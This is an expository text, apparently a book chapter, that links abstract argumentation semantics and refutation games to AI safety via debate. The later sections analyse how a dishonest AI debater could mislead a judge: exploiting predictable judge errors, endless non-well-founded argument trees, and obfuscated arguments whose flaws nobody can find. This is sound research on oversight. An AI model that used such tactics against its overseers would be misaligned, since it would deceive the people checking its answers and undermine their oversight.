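Semantics that researchers proposed after 1995 mostly differ from Dung's in how they handle cycles, so it is no surprise that several agree with his when there are none. Semi-stable semantics does so because it chooses among the complete extensions. In a finite acyclic graph, G is the only one and it is stable, which also fixes the result of each of the following:

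- Ideal semantics picks the largest admissible set that lies inside every preferred extension. The only preferred extension is G, so that set is G itself.
- Eager semantics does the same with semi-stable extensions, and also gives G.
- Stage semantics picks the conflict-free sets that, together with the arguments they attack, cover as much of the graph as possible. G covers everything, so any other such set would have to cover everything too, and would then be a second stable extension.
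- CF2 semantics goes through the components in the order of the attacks and picks the largest conflict-free sets in each. When every component is a single argument that doesn't attack itself, this means accepting the unattacked arguments, deleting what they attack, and repeating, which is how we found the grounded labelling.

All of these, and semi-stable semantics, also agree with G on graphs that have cycles but pass the exact test. For CF2, this takes a separate proof, which Baroni and colleagues cite.

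One undecided argument is enough to make the semantics disagree. Suppose that a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks itself. The grounded labelling has a in, b out and c undecided. Semi-stable, ideal, eager and CF2 semantics all accept only a. Stage semantics gives two extensions, {a} and {b}, because {a} covers (contains or attacks) a and b, {b} covers b and c, and neither covers everything the other does. It can therefore accept b, which a defeats, instead of a, which nothing attacks. Baroni and colleagues find this hard to justify.

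### Semantics that disagree even on trees

Naive semantics ignores the direction of attacks, so it disagrees with the other semantics on every acyclic graph with at least one attack. If a attacks b and there are no other arguments, all the semantics above accept only a, while naive semantics gives two extensions, {a} and {b}. Any larger acyclic graph with an attack also has at least two naive extensions, because one contains the attacker and another contains its target.

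Some semantics give each argument a number rather than a label. Baroni and colleagues mention weighted and probabilistic versions, among others. A simple rule of this kind sets

strength of a = 1 / (1 + the sum of the strengths of a's attackers).

An unattacked argument has strength 1. On a finite acyclic graph, we can work out the other strengths in order of height, so each argument gets exactly one strength. But these strengths need not match the arguments' labels.

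A claim that is out can have a higher strength than a claim that is in. Suppose a claim faces three objections, each refuted by one unattacked reply. Each objection has strength 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so the claim has strength 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4. It is in because all its attackers are out. Another claim faces a single unanswered objection, so it is out, but its strength is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

No other cut-off works either. A claim with n refuted objections is in, but its strength is 2/(n + 2), which approaches 0 as n grows. If it is the only attacker of a second claim, that second claim is out, but its strength is (n + 2)/(n + 4), which approaches 1, the strength of an unattacked argument.

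The bridge tree shows that a decisive argument may change the score very little. In that tree, x and q have strength 0.5, y has about 0.67 and c has about 0.46. If the resident points out that the photographs show a different bridge, c changes from out to in, but its strength rises only to about 0.48.

Under this rule, an objection keeps half its force after a successful reply. That may suit a judge who suspects that some replies are mistaken. It also lets a debater lower the score of a sound claim by raising many objections, even if the other side refutes them all.

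## Why the label of a claim equals the outcome of a game

The labelling methods described so far work on a whole graph at once. Two people can also find the label of a single claim by arguing about it, if they both argue well.

In the refutation game, Alice states a claim, Bob states an argument that attacks it, Alice attacks Bob's argument, and so on. Each player must attack the argument that the other has just stated, and a player who can't loses. In a finite acyclic graph every game ends, because no argument can come up twice.

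Let v(a) be the result for the player who has just stated a, if both sides play as well as possible from then on: +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If nothing attacks a, the other player cannot reply, so v(a) = +1. Otherwise the other player states some attacker b and gets v(b), so they choose the attacker with the highest value. One player's win is the other's loss, which gives

v(a) = −max v(b), taken over all attackers b of a.

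### The proof

In a finite acyclic graph, v(a) = +1 exactly when a is in. The proof goes by induction on height, like the one that built the labels:

- If a has height 0, nothing attacks it, so v(a) = +1 and a is in.
- If a has a greater height, suppose the claim holds for all arguments of lower height, which include all of a's attackers. If every attacker is out, each has value −1, so v(a) = +1, and a is in. If some attacker is in, the maximum is +1, so v(a) = −1, and a is out.

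All four semantics give this label by Theorem 30, so the best play in the game leads to their common verdict. The result also holds in infinite well-founded graphs, by the same reasoning as in Dung's proof. If an argument's value and label did not match, one of its attackers would have the same mismatch, and repeating this step would give an endless chain of attackers. This is impossible because a graph is well-founded exactly when no refutation game on it can go on forever.

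On the bridge tree, v(p) = v(r) = +1, so v(x) = v(q) = −1 and v(y) = +1. The claim that the bridge can reopen therefore has value v(c) = −max(−1, +1) = −1, which means Bob can refute it if he chooses the right reply. If he says that the inspection is out of date (y), Alice can only answer that the water never reached the bridge, and he wins with the photographs. If he says that the engineer had no licence (x), she points to the register and he loses, although c is labelled out.

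### Minimax and NOR gates

Programs that play chess or Go use the same calculation, called minimax. It is usually written from one player's point of view, taking the maximum at that player's turns and the minimum at the opponent's. From Alice's point of view, reply x leads to +1 and reply y to −1, so Bob chooses y, the minimum. The formula for v instead switches the point of view at every move, so it needs only the maximum and a minus sign.

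The labels also match the outputs of a logic circuit with one NOR gate per argument, where each gate's inputs are the outputs of the attackers' gates. A NOR gate outputs 1 when none of its inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise, so an argument is in exactly when its gate outputs 1. The gates at p and r have no inputs, so they output 1. The gates at x and q output 0, the one at y outputs 1, and the one at c outputs 0.

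### What a winning strategy contains

A winning strategy is a plan that wins whatever the opponent does. Caminada writes it as a tree that branches only at the opponent's turns, with one move for each of the player's own turns and an answer to every reply the opponent could make. Bob's strategy against c is to state y and answer q with r. If Alice had two possible replies to y, he would need an answer to each.

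For example, suppose that the tree extends 20 levels below the claim, that every argument above the bottom level has two attackers, and that a judge can check directly whether each of the 1,048,576 arguments at the bottom is sound. A winning strategy branches at only half of the levels, so it reaches 1,024 of the bottom arguments. Anyone who has the strategy can prove the value of the claim with 1,024 checks.

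Finding the value without knowing the strategy can take far more checks. For any fixed method of choosing what to check next, some tree forces the search to check all 1,048,576 arguments. In that tree, whichever of an argument's two attackers the search settles first is labelled out, so the argument's label depends on the other attacker. This holds at every level, so the root's label is not determined until the last check.

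Checking attackers in random order reduces the average number of checks. If an argument is out because exactly one of its two attackers is in, the search checks that attacker first half of the time and can then skip the other. Let I(h) be the highest average number of checks for an argument that is in and has h levels below it, and let O(h) be the same for an argument that is out. An argument is in only if both attackers are out, so I(h) = 2·O(h−1). For an argument that is out, the worst case is one attacker in and one out, so O(h) = I(h−1) + ½·O(h−1). Starting from I(0) = O(0) = 1, the average for 20 levels is at most about 38,000 checks.

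A judge who watches one game sees only one argument from the bottom level. The result of that game matches the claim's label only if the players choose well, as Bob's mistake with x shows.

### Turning a graph into a tree

In an acyclic graph that is not a tree, one argument can attack several others, as the passport objection attacked both Bali and Lisbon. Copying such arguments turns the graph into a tree. We start from the root claim, add a copy of each of its attackers, then a separate copy of each attacker of each copy, and so on. Every node of the tree stands for one path of attacks that ends at the root. Each copy has copies of the original's attackers, so by induction on height it gets the same label as the original. The root therefore keeps its label, and the refutation game stays the same because the players follow only one path.

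The tree can be much larger than the graph. Suppose that two arguments attack the root, another two each attack both of those, and so on for n levels. The graph has 2n + 1 arguments. In the tree, the number of nodes doubles at each level, for a total of 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. For n = 20, the graph has 41 arguments and the tree has 2,097,151 nodes. The counting program described earlier labels the graph by following each of its 78 attacks once.

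Winning strategies can grow in the same way. *Strong admissibility revisited* (Caminada and Dunne, 2019) describes a graph with 2n + 2 arguments, for odd n, in which the strategy for the root claim splits in two at every turn of the opponent. The strategy has 2^((n+1)/2) branches, each a possible game. With 80 arguments, it has 1,048,576.

### Won, lost and drawn

If the graph has cycles, a refutation game may never end. Ludäscher and Xia (2023), in *Games and Argumentation*, compare two rules from separate fields:

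- defeated(X) ← attacks(Y, X), not defeated(Y)
- win(X) ← move(X, Y), not win(Y)

Argumentation researchers use the rule for "defeated" to evaluate arguments. Database researchers use the rule for "win" to solve games in which two players take turns moving a pebble along the arrows of a graph, and a player who cannot move loses. The rules differ only in the names and in the direction of the arrows. If a move goes from an argument to one of its attackers, the pebble game is the refutation game.

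The labels then describe the position of the player who must refute an argument:

| Label of the argument | Position of the player who must refute it |
|---|---|
| in | lost |
| out | won |
| undecided | drawn |

*On the Structure of Game Provenance and its Applications* (2024) calls this match somewhat counterintuitive, since accepted arguments correspond to lost positions. They correspond this way because the game's result is given for the player who has to answer the argument.

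For arguments labelled in or out, the match between label and game outcome follows from the step-by-step construction of the grounded labelling. If an argument is undecided, the player who must refute it can always reply with an undecided attacker, and the opponent can then do the same. Neither player runs out of replies, so neither can force a win. In the Nixon graph, for example, the players repeat the Quaker and Republican arguments forever.

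*First-Order Provenance Games* (2013) gives the general result that the well-founded semantics of logic programs, which corresponds to grounded semantics, identifies the won, lost and drawn positions of any finite game. Stable models can fail to do so, as *Logica-TGD* (2025) points out. The Nixon graph has two stable models, and each marks a position as won where best play gives a draw. The graph of the three witnesses has no stable models, although that game is also a draw. Ludäscher and Xia leave open whether stable models have a natural meaning for games.

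Theorem 30 shows that nothing stays undecided in a finite acyclic graph, which means that the game on such a graph has no drawn positions. But on the endless line of replies, every position is drawn.

Ludäscher and Xia also give each position a length, which is the number of moves the game lasts when the winner hurries and the loser delays. An unattacked argument has length 0. The length of an argument that is out is one more than that of its shortest attacker that is in, and the length of an attacked argument that is in is one more than that of its longest attacker. On the bridge tree, c has length 3, for the moves y, q and r. If c also had an unattacked attacker, its length would be 1, however long the other branches were.

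### Argument games and repetition

In two of the argument games that Caminada describes, a proponent defends a claim against an opponent, and the player who makes the last move wins. People can't play forever, so argument games have rules about repetition that turn a draw into a win for one side. These two games differ mainly in who may repeat.

In the Standard Grounded Game, the proponent may not repeat an argument but the opponent may. If the proponent starts with the Quaker argument and the opponent replies with the Republican one, the proponent has no legal reply and loses. The proponent would also lose by starting with the Republican argument, which matches the grounded extension being empty. An argument is in the grounded extension exactly when the proponent has a winning strategy for it, at least if every argument has finitely many attackers.

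In the game for preferred semantics, the proponent may repeat an argument but the opponent may not. The opponent may, however, attack any of the proponent's earlier arguments. Here the proponent can answer the Republican argument by repeating the Quaker one, and the opponent has no reply. The proponent can win with either argument, just as each belongs to a preferred extension. Caminada (2018), in *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*, describes the difference as one between showing that a reasonable person can accept an argument and showing that they have to.

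In the Standard Grounded Game, a single win proves little, because the opponent may have played badly. Caminada, in *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics*, designed the Grounded Discussion Game to remove this weakness. It has four kinds of move:

- The proponent claims that an argument has to be the case.
- The opponent objects that one of its attackers can be the case.
- The opponent concedes one of the proponent's arguments after retracting all its attackers.
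- The opponent retracts an objection after conceding one of its attackers.

The game stops when no move is possible or when an argument has come up twice. The proponent wins if the opponent has conceded the main claim.

On the bridge tree, Alice claims that c has to be the case, and Bob objects with x. Alice answers with p. Nothing attacks p, so Bob concedes it and retracts x. He would now have lost the refutation game, but here he can go back to c and object with y. Alice answers with q, Bob objects with r, and Alice has no reply, so Bob wins.

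The opponent cannot concede a claim before retracting every attacker, so a single win by the proponent proves that the claim is in the grounded extension. A loss does not prove the opposite, since the proponent may have chosen a bad reply when a good one existed. If the proponent always answers with the argument that wins fastest, the game takes two moves for each argument it uses, or 160 moves in Caminada and Dunne's example with 80 arguments. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that lets users explore this game in plain English, for instance on a lawsuit about who owned a baseball. A language model translates what users write into formal rules, but a separate program computes the labels.

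Rules about repetition never matter on a tree. In the refutation game, a player could repeat an argument only by following a cycle, and a tree has none. In the Grounded Discussion Game, players can return to earlier arguments and open new branches. But each argument in a tree attacks only one other, so it can come up only as a reply to that one, and the opponent is not allowed to raise a retracted objection again.

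On an acyclic graph with shared arguments, a badly chosen rule can make the game's outcome differ from the label. Suppose that A attacks B, B attacks both C and E, C attacks D, and D attacks E. Then A, C and E are in. Caminada discusses an earlier game, the Grounded Persuasion Game, in which the proponent of E has to list E's attackers, B and D, and claim that both are out. If the opponent first asks why D is out, the proponent answers that C is in. If the opponent then asks why C is in, the proponent would have to answer that B is out. The rules forbid this because the proponent has not yet defended its earlier claim about B, so the proponent loses although E is in. In the tree made by copying, C and E have different copies of B, so the problem does not arise.

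### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable sets

Stable extensions are older than argumentation theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied games in which players form coalitions and divide what they earn. One division dominates another if every member of some coalition gets more under it and the coalition can secure that much by itself. Their solution to such a game is a set S of divisions such that no member of S dominates another, and every division outside S is dominated by some member of S. If "dominates" means "attacks", this is the definition of a stable extension, as Dung states in his Theorem 37.

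One of Dung's examples has three players, any two of whom can earn 2 units together, while a player alone earns nothing. The divisions (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) form a solution. In any other division, at least two players get less than 1, and they would both do better by sharing 2 units equally.

This game has infinitely many solutions, so by Theorem 30 the graph of its divisions cannot be well-founded. The graph contains a cycle because the second and third players prefer (0, 1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5, 0), the first and third prefer (0.5, 0, 1.5) to (0, 1, 1), and the first and second prefer (1.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.5, 0, 1.5).

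Von Neumann and Morgenstern expected every such game to have a solution. About twenty years later, Lucas constructed a ten-player game without one, and the economist Martin Shubik argued that games without solutions still describe meaningful economies. Dung concludes that an attack graph without a stable extension need not contain a mistake.

In the refutation game, a player who always answers from a stable set S never runs out of replies, because any attack on a member of S comes from outside S, and S contains an attack on every argument outside it. In a well-founded graph every game ends, so this player wins. In the Nixon graph, each player can answer from a different stable set, so the game never ends.

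### Debate as a tree too large to write down

The arguments in the refutation game are fixed in advance, whereas the tree in an AI debate includes everything the debaters could say. The main theorem of Irving and colleagues concerns the value of such a tree.

They replace the human judge with a program H that reads the question q and the whole debate, and answers yes or no. H has to run in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Alice tries to make H answer yes, and Bob tries to make it answer no. If Alice speaks first and last, she can win exactly when

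there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes,

where the x's are the statements in order. "There is" takes a maximum over Alice's choices, and "for every" takes a minimum over Bob's, so this formula is minimax written in words.

We can also write it as an attack tree. The root is the claim that the answer is no. Each of Alice's possible opening statements attacks the root, each possible reply by Bob attacks the statement before it, and so on. If H would answer no at the end of a debate, we add an argument attacking Alice's last statement. The root is then out exactly when Alice can win.

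The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which the best play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because a textbook result turns every such problem into a formula of this shape. Without a debate, the judge can only solve problems in P, those that a program can solve in polynomial time. One statement extends this to NP, where a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Each further statement adds a level of the polynomial hierarchy. Most researchers believe that these classes are all different, but nobody has proved it.

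Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a debate about the number of primes up to x. If x has 1,000 binary digits, no judge could test every number. Alice states how many primes there are up to x and up to x/2, which fixes the count for each half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, and Bob identifies one that is. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 1,000 rounds a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Alice's winning strategy has to cover all of the roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers Bob could have steered the debate to, but the judge checks only one.

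The theorem makes strong assumptions. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The judge is a program chosen to suit the problem, and its decision at the end of every possible debate defines who wins. A human judge is not chosen this way and makes mistakes. The debaters also need evidence that is guaranteed to be true. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees it. They present the results as analogies and don't expect practical training methods to solve every problem in PSPACE.

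Even rare mistakes by the judge matter, because a debater who plays perfectly will find them. Suppose Bob has refuted a false claim, and Alice has 1,000 possible replies, all of them bad. If the judge would wrongly accept each reply with probability 0.1%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

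## What the last unrefuted claim shows about the whole tree

When an AI debate ends, the judge has read one path through the attack tree but has to rule on the root claim, whose label depends on all the branches. Under the simplest rule, the last-unrefuted-claim rule, a side wins if the other side has not refuted its latest claim.

Dung's paper and the original debate proposal by Irving and colleagues both contain a version of the rule, though neither uses this name. Dung's version is his saying about the last word. In the debate proposal, a statement stands once the other agent resigns, but an agent may resign even though a refutation exists.

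### When the rule gives the right verdict

The refutation game applies the rule to debates that continue until somebody has no reply. Its value equals the root's label, but the value assumes that both sides play as well as possible. The rule needs less than that. On a finite attack tree, it gives the right verdict whenever the side with a winning strategy follows it, whatever the other side does:

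- Suppose the root is in. Then the attacking side can only state something that is out, and the defender can always answer with another argument that is in, like the player who answers from a stable set. The tree is finite, so the attacking side eventually runs out of replies. The last claim is the defender's.
- Suppose the root is out. Then the attacking side can open with an attacker that is in. From there it is in the same position as the defender in the first case, so the last claim is its own.

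A judge who sees only the transcript doesn't know whether the winner followed such a strategy. Suppose the debaters stated a₀, a₁ and so on up to aₙ, and nothing attacks aₙ. Then aₙ is in and aₙ₋₁ is out, whatever the rest of the tree contains. But aₙ₋₂ is in only if all its other attackers are out too, and the transcript doesn't include them. So the verdict depends on the replies the loser could have made but didn't. The winner's unused replies don't matter, because one good reply is enough to refute a claim.

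On the bridge tree, the line c, y, q, r gives a reliable verdict. A judge who knows that q was Alice's only answer to y can conclude that c is out. The line c, x, p is unreliable because Bob left y unused, so the rule gives Alice the win although c is out.

### Mistakes by the debaters

To refute c, Bob has to open with y rather than x and then answer q with r. If he finds each right reply with probability 0.9 and Alice never errs, he wins with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the verdict is wrong in 19% of debates. If the refutation took seven right replies, he would succeed only 48% of the time.

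Mistakes by the other side make up for little of this. If Alice also finds each of her replies with probability 0.9, Bob wins in three ways:

- He opens with x and Alice misses p: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.
- He opens with y and Alice misses q: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
- He opens with y, Alice finds q and he finds r: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

The total is 0.829, so the verdict is still wrong in 17% of debates.

Irving and colleagues accept that no practical system will play perfectly. They hope that debaters close to perfect play will sometimes miss arguments without trying to mislead, but call this "far from a solid argument". They also want the debaters to be about equally strong, because a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Two copies of the same model are equally strong, but they probably share the same gaps in knowledge. If neither copy knows about the photographs, neither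 will mention them, and c stands.

A verdict that is only a win or a loss also rewards gambling. In Go, a player who is behind may start a large fight, which lowers the expected score but raises the chance of winning. A losing debater may gamble in the same way, by looking for a subtle argument that could turn out to be important or by misleading the judge. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could instead give a score between −1 and 1, so that debaters would be penalized for risky moves that lower their average score.

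### When a judge settles the last claim

The labelling rules mark every unattacked argument as "in", but a judge may reject a claim that nobody has answered. We can represent the rejection as a new unattacked argument, "the judge finds this claim false", that attacks the rejected claim. The graph is still a tree, so Dung's theorem and the proof above apply.

A mistake by the judge then adds or removes a leaf, and this may or may not change the root's label. If the judge wrongly rejects the photographs, c's label changes to in, as it did when the resident objected to them. If the judge wrongly rejects the register instead, x's label changes to in, but c stays out.

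Such mistakes do more harm when a debater can predict them. In the earlier example of 1,000 bad replies, Alice wins 63% of the time if she knows the judge's weak points, but only 0.1% of the time if she picks a reply at random.

Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind with a fixed, unreliable judge. Two agents saw a handwritten digit that the judge could not see. One agent named the true digit and the other a false one. They took turns revealing one non-blank pixel at a time, up to six in total, and could not lie about them. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from six random pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy. At the end, the judge decided which of the two digits fitted the pixels better.

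The agents chose their pixels by searching possible continuations, with full access to the judge. The honest agent won 88.9% of the time, even though the liar could use whichever of the nine false digits worked best. With four pixels, the judge was 48.2% accurate on random pixels, and the honest agent won 85.2% of the time. So good play can lead away from the judge's mistakes as well as towards them. But part of the gain may come from the judge's easier task of choosing between two digits rather than ten.

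When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won whenever the judge guessed wrong, the honest agent's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%. The lies that succeeded were mostly about eights and nines, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the agents could reveal only pixels that were not blank. Revealing a blank spot where an 8 has a line would have shown that a digit was not an 8, but the rules did not allow this move, so that refutation was missing from the debate tree.

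Irving and colleagues worry that human judges may show belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. One remedy they suggest is a majority vote of several judges. If three judges each err independently with probability 0.1, the majority errs with probability 0.028, but a vote does not remove a bias that all three share.

### When a limit ends the debate

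A limit on the number of replies cuts off the bottom of the tree, which turns the lowest remaining arguments into unattacked ones. On the bridge tree, each extra reply reverses the verdict:

| Replies allowed after c | Arguments left in the tree | Label of c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | c | in |
| 1 | c, x, y | out |
| 2 | c, x, y, p, q | in |
| 3 | all six | out |

With a limit of two replies, Alice wins even if Bob plays perfectly, because he never gets to mention the photographs. The winner alternates in the same way for a chain of any length, as it did when we cut off the endless line of replies.

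The errors follow a pattern. When both sides play as well as the limit allows, a wrong verdict always favours the side with the last turn. Suppose that the limit is even, so the last turn belongs to the root's defender:

- If the root is in, the defender always has a reply. Either the attacking side runs out of replies or the defender makes the final statement, and the defender wins in both cases. The verdict is right.
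- If the root is out, the attacking side wins only if it can leave the defender without a reply before the limit. If the defender can hold out that long, the defender makes the final statement and wins wrongly.

With an odd limit, the sides change places. So a win by the side without the last turn is reliable under best play, however short the debate. A judge can therefore run the same debate with two limits, say six and seven replies. The root is in if it wins with seven replies, when its opponent speaks last, and out if it loses with six, when its defender speaks last. If neither happens, six replies are too few to settle the question.

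Irving and colleagues deal with such questions by rewarding an agent that admits ignorance and can justify it. In their example, two agents have 100 moves to debate who wins a longer game. Alice says that the game will go on too long to settle in that time. They then play the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her. Otherwise she has shown that the result depends on longer lines of play. This would give the judge a third verdict, like the label "undecided". The judge would have to be strict about accepting it, since debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know. Irving and colleagues also suggest asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. If the opinion is still changing with every statement at the end, the debate isn't working.

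Some questions need a minimum number of rounds. If two agents disagree about the average of 1,048,576 measurements, the halving method from the debate about primes takes 20 splits to reach a single measurement that the judge can check.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied the effect of debate length mathematically. They define the debate error as the distance between the winning answer and the true one, and call a debate truth-promoting if best play always makes this error zero. In their simplest model, called feature debate, a long list of facts describes the world, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Each debater first states an answer, a number between 0 and 1, and then they take turns revealing facts. After N turns each, the judge forms the best estimate from the revealed facts, and the debater whose answer is closer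 to that estimate wins.

Kovařík and Carey prove that such a debate is truth-promoting if the question depends on at most N facts, because either debater can then reveal all of them alone. With one more relevant fact, the debaters' answers can be as far from the truth as an uninformed guess. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of four fair coins landed heads, and each debater has three turns. If one debater reveals three of the coins and the other spends every turn on irrelevant facts, the judge is still at 50%, so both debaters do best to answer 0.5.

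The model leaves out lies about single facts, because an opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. It also has no attacks, so its verdict comes from the judge's estimate, not from the last unrefuted claim. Speaking last still helps, since the second debater can respond to everything the first has revealed, so Kovařík and Carey choose the order at random.

### Do argument trees have to end before the debate does?

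The proof for the last-unrefuted-claim rule assumes that somebody eventually has no reply. Abram Demski and Rohin Shah, two AI safety researchers, argued about this assumption in the comments on Demski's post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Demski assumes that every dishonest argument has an honest refutation that a judge would accept, but not that honest arguments are safe from convincing dishonest refutations. A losing debater could then keep replying until the debate stops and might have the last word. Demski put the chance of that at about 50%, which is better for the debater than a certain loss.

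His remedy was to score every statement instead of the whole debate. The judge assesses each reply as if nobody will answer it. A convincing refutation earns its speaker 1 point and costs the opponent 2. The unequal numbers are meant to make a beaten debater stop. Suppose that the debate ends after any given statement with probability p, and that the honest side exposes a lie whenever it gets the chance:

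- If a refuted debater loses only 1 point, a lie earns 1 point and then loses it again unless the debate ends first. The expected gain is 1 − (1 − p) = p, so lying is always better than conceding.
- If a refuted debater loses 2 points, the expected gain is 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1. For p = 0.1 this is −0.8, so conceding is better.

Shah saw no need for the unequal scores. He argued that if every line of argument ends before the debate does, the honest side always gets the last word, so honesty is the only best strategy under ordinary win-or-lose scoring. If every argument, including the honest ones, has a convincing refutation, honesty is still one of the best strategies, but lying does just as well. He argued that no scoring rule can help in that case, because nothing in the game lets the players tell an honest statement from a dishonest one.

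He also objected that the 2-point penalty can deter the honest side from replying. If the first speaker opens with a lie, the second gains 1 point by refuting it but loses 2 if the first then finds a convincing dishonest reply. When the chance of such a reply is above one half, the second speaker does better to concede, leaving the lie unrefuted. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem.

In terms of attack graphs, Shah's first case is a finite tree whose height is within the depth limit, where the rule gives the right verdict. His second case is a graph with no unattacked arguments, like the endless line of replies, where whoever happens to speak when the debate stops gets the last word. Demski worried about this second case, writing that a dishonest player could use "flawless but non-well-founded argument trees". In his example, one player claims that 2 + 2 = 5 because 2 + 3 = 6, and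 defends the second sum in the same way as the first. Each step follows from the next, but no step reaches something the judge can check. Shah preferred rules that require each side to address the other's claims, which would stop a player from leading the debate down such a tree. Another commenter pointed out that an answer whose supporting tree fits within the limit beats any answer that needs a deeper one, so the danger is limited to questions where no answer has a short enough tree.

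In a note he later added to the post, Demski conceded that if a dishonest player can argue forever, a judge cannot tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one, and that he had given little argument for the unequal scores. He did not adopt Shah's assumption that convincing lies eventually run out, because he suspected that a clever enough opponent could find a convincing reply to anything. He preferred to assume that such replies are harder to find during training than honest ones. This changes the claim from one about best play to one about what training discovers, and Demski said he would find it hard to become confident in it. Spelling out the argument made him somewhat less convinced by debate.

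Shah's point about equilibrium seems right, because it follows from the structure of the game. But it doesn't resolve Demski's remaining worry about how hard it is to search the tree.

Their dispute over the unequal scores is an example of the design problem Heckett describes. Raising the penalty from 1 point to 2 removes one reason to lie, but it also gives honest debaters a reason to keep quiet.

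Demski also gave an example of a question that no tree can settle. Suppose Plato ate fish two days before he met Socrates, but no evidence of the meal survives. Then "fish" is true, but nobody can defend it. Shah agreed that debate would not produce this answer. The surviving answer would be that nobody can tell from the available information.

### Refutations that nobody can find

The rule can fail even when the tree is finite, shorter than the debate and judged without error, because the debaters cannot find the winning line. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, report seeing this in tests with human debaters and judges. In their protocol, each side states a set of claims, the debate continues on one disputed claim, and whoever wins the final round wins the debate. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error without either side knowing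 where it was. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration is a debate over whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge, has any prime factors apart from itself. The honest debater runs a fast test which shows that it does, and explains why the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater cannot tell which without factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do quickly. Each further round splits the interval again, so a debater who can only guess would have to guess right about a thousand times in a row.

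In this debate's attack tree, the dishonest claim is out, and some line of replies refutes it. But the proof of the rule depends on a debater following the winning strategy, which no debater with limited computing power can find. The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint as the honest one, that the reliability proof must contain a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who might notice that checking a short proof is much easier than searching for factors. They had more trouble with physics, where they could build such arguments for every question they studied. In their method, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and then supports that subclaim with another chosen the same way. If the answer is wrong and the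 subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is 1 in 1,024, so the argument almost certainly contains a false claim, though the debater doesn't know which one.

A judge who checks a single step learns little. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a step chosen at random is sound 99.9% of the time. To have an even chance of finding the error, the judge has to check 500 different steps. Honest arguments can look much the same as flawed ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of the tree for one honest argument about physics and already had about 30 claims. The debaters differed most on a claim that the honest one gave a probability of about 100% and the dishonest one about 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

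Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, we can essentially trust only the conclusions it could verify with its own resources. If the judge could check every step, the debaters could write out their whole arguments and no debate would be needed. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, attribute the problem to earlier protocols in which a debater loses by failing to find a flaw in the opponent's argument. A dishonest debater can then force a draw with arguments whose flaws nobody can find.

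### Paying for probabilities instead of refutations

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol that moves the burden to the side making the argument. Alice, the prover, supports her answer with subclaims. Bob, the estimator, does not have to find the flaw and only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

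1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply that his earlier probability was wrong in the direction Alice named, she gains points in proportion to the gap. If they imply the opposite, she loses points.
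4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice has made ten subclaims and one of them is false, but neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one she picks is probably true, so Bob's probability is off by only 0.1. If she does the same again in the next round, it is off by about 0.01. She gains almost nothing, because she cannot show that any single probability is unreasonable. Bob would probably have lost this debate under the last-unrefuted-claim rule.

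Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice earns at least a known minimum, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, if she answers honestly, can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable way of breaking the question down. They also prove that, whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with limited extra computing power who keeps her average earnings close to that minimum multiplied by the fraction of questions she answers correctly. Without a stable breakdown, Alice may lose with a true answer, but the second result still holds, so she cannot gain on average from a false one.

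An argument is stable if small errors in its subclaims cause only small errors in its conclusion. It is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. The majority disappears only if at least a quarter of the supporting studies are wrong. If a random quarter of them are wrong, each has a probability of 1/4 of being wrong and the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem that the July 2026 revision corrects.

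Arguments are least stable when every step has to hold. If a conclusion needs all q of its subclaims, ρ is q, because the errors can occur at different times and any one of them defeats the conclusion. Long proofs have this form, and so do many of the arguments that troubled Barnes and Christiano.

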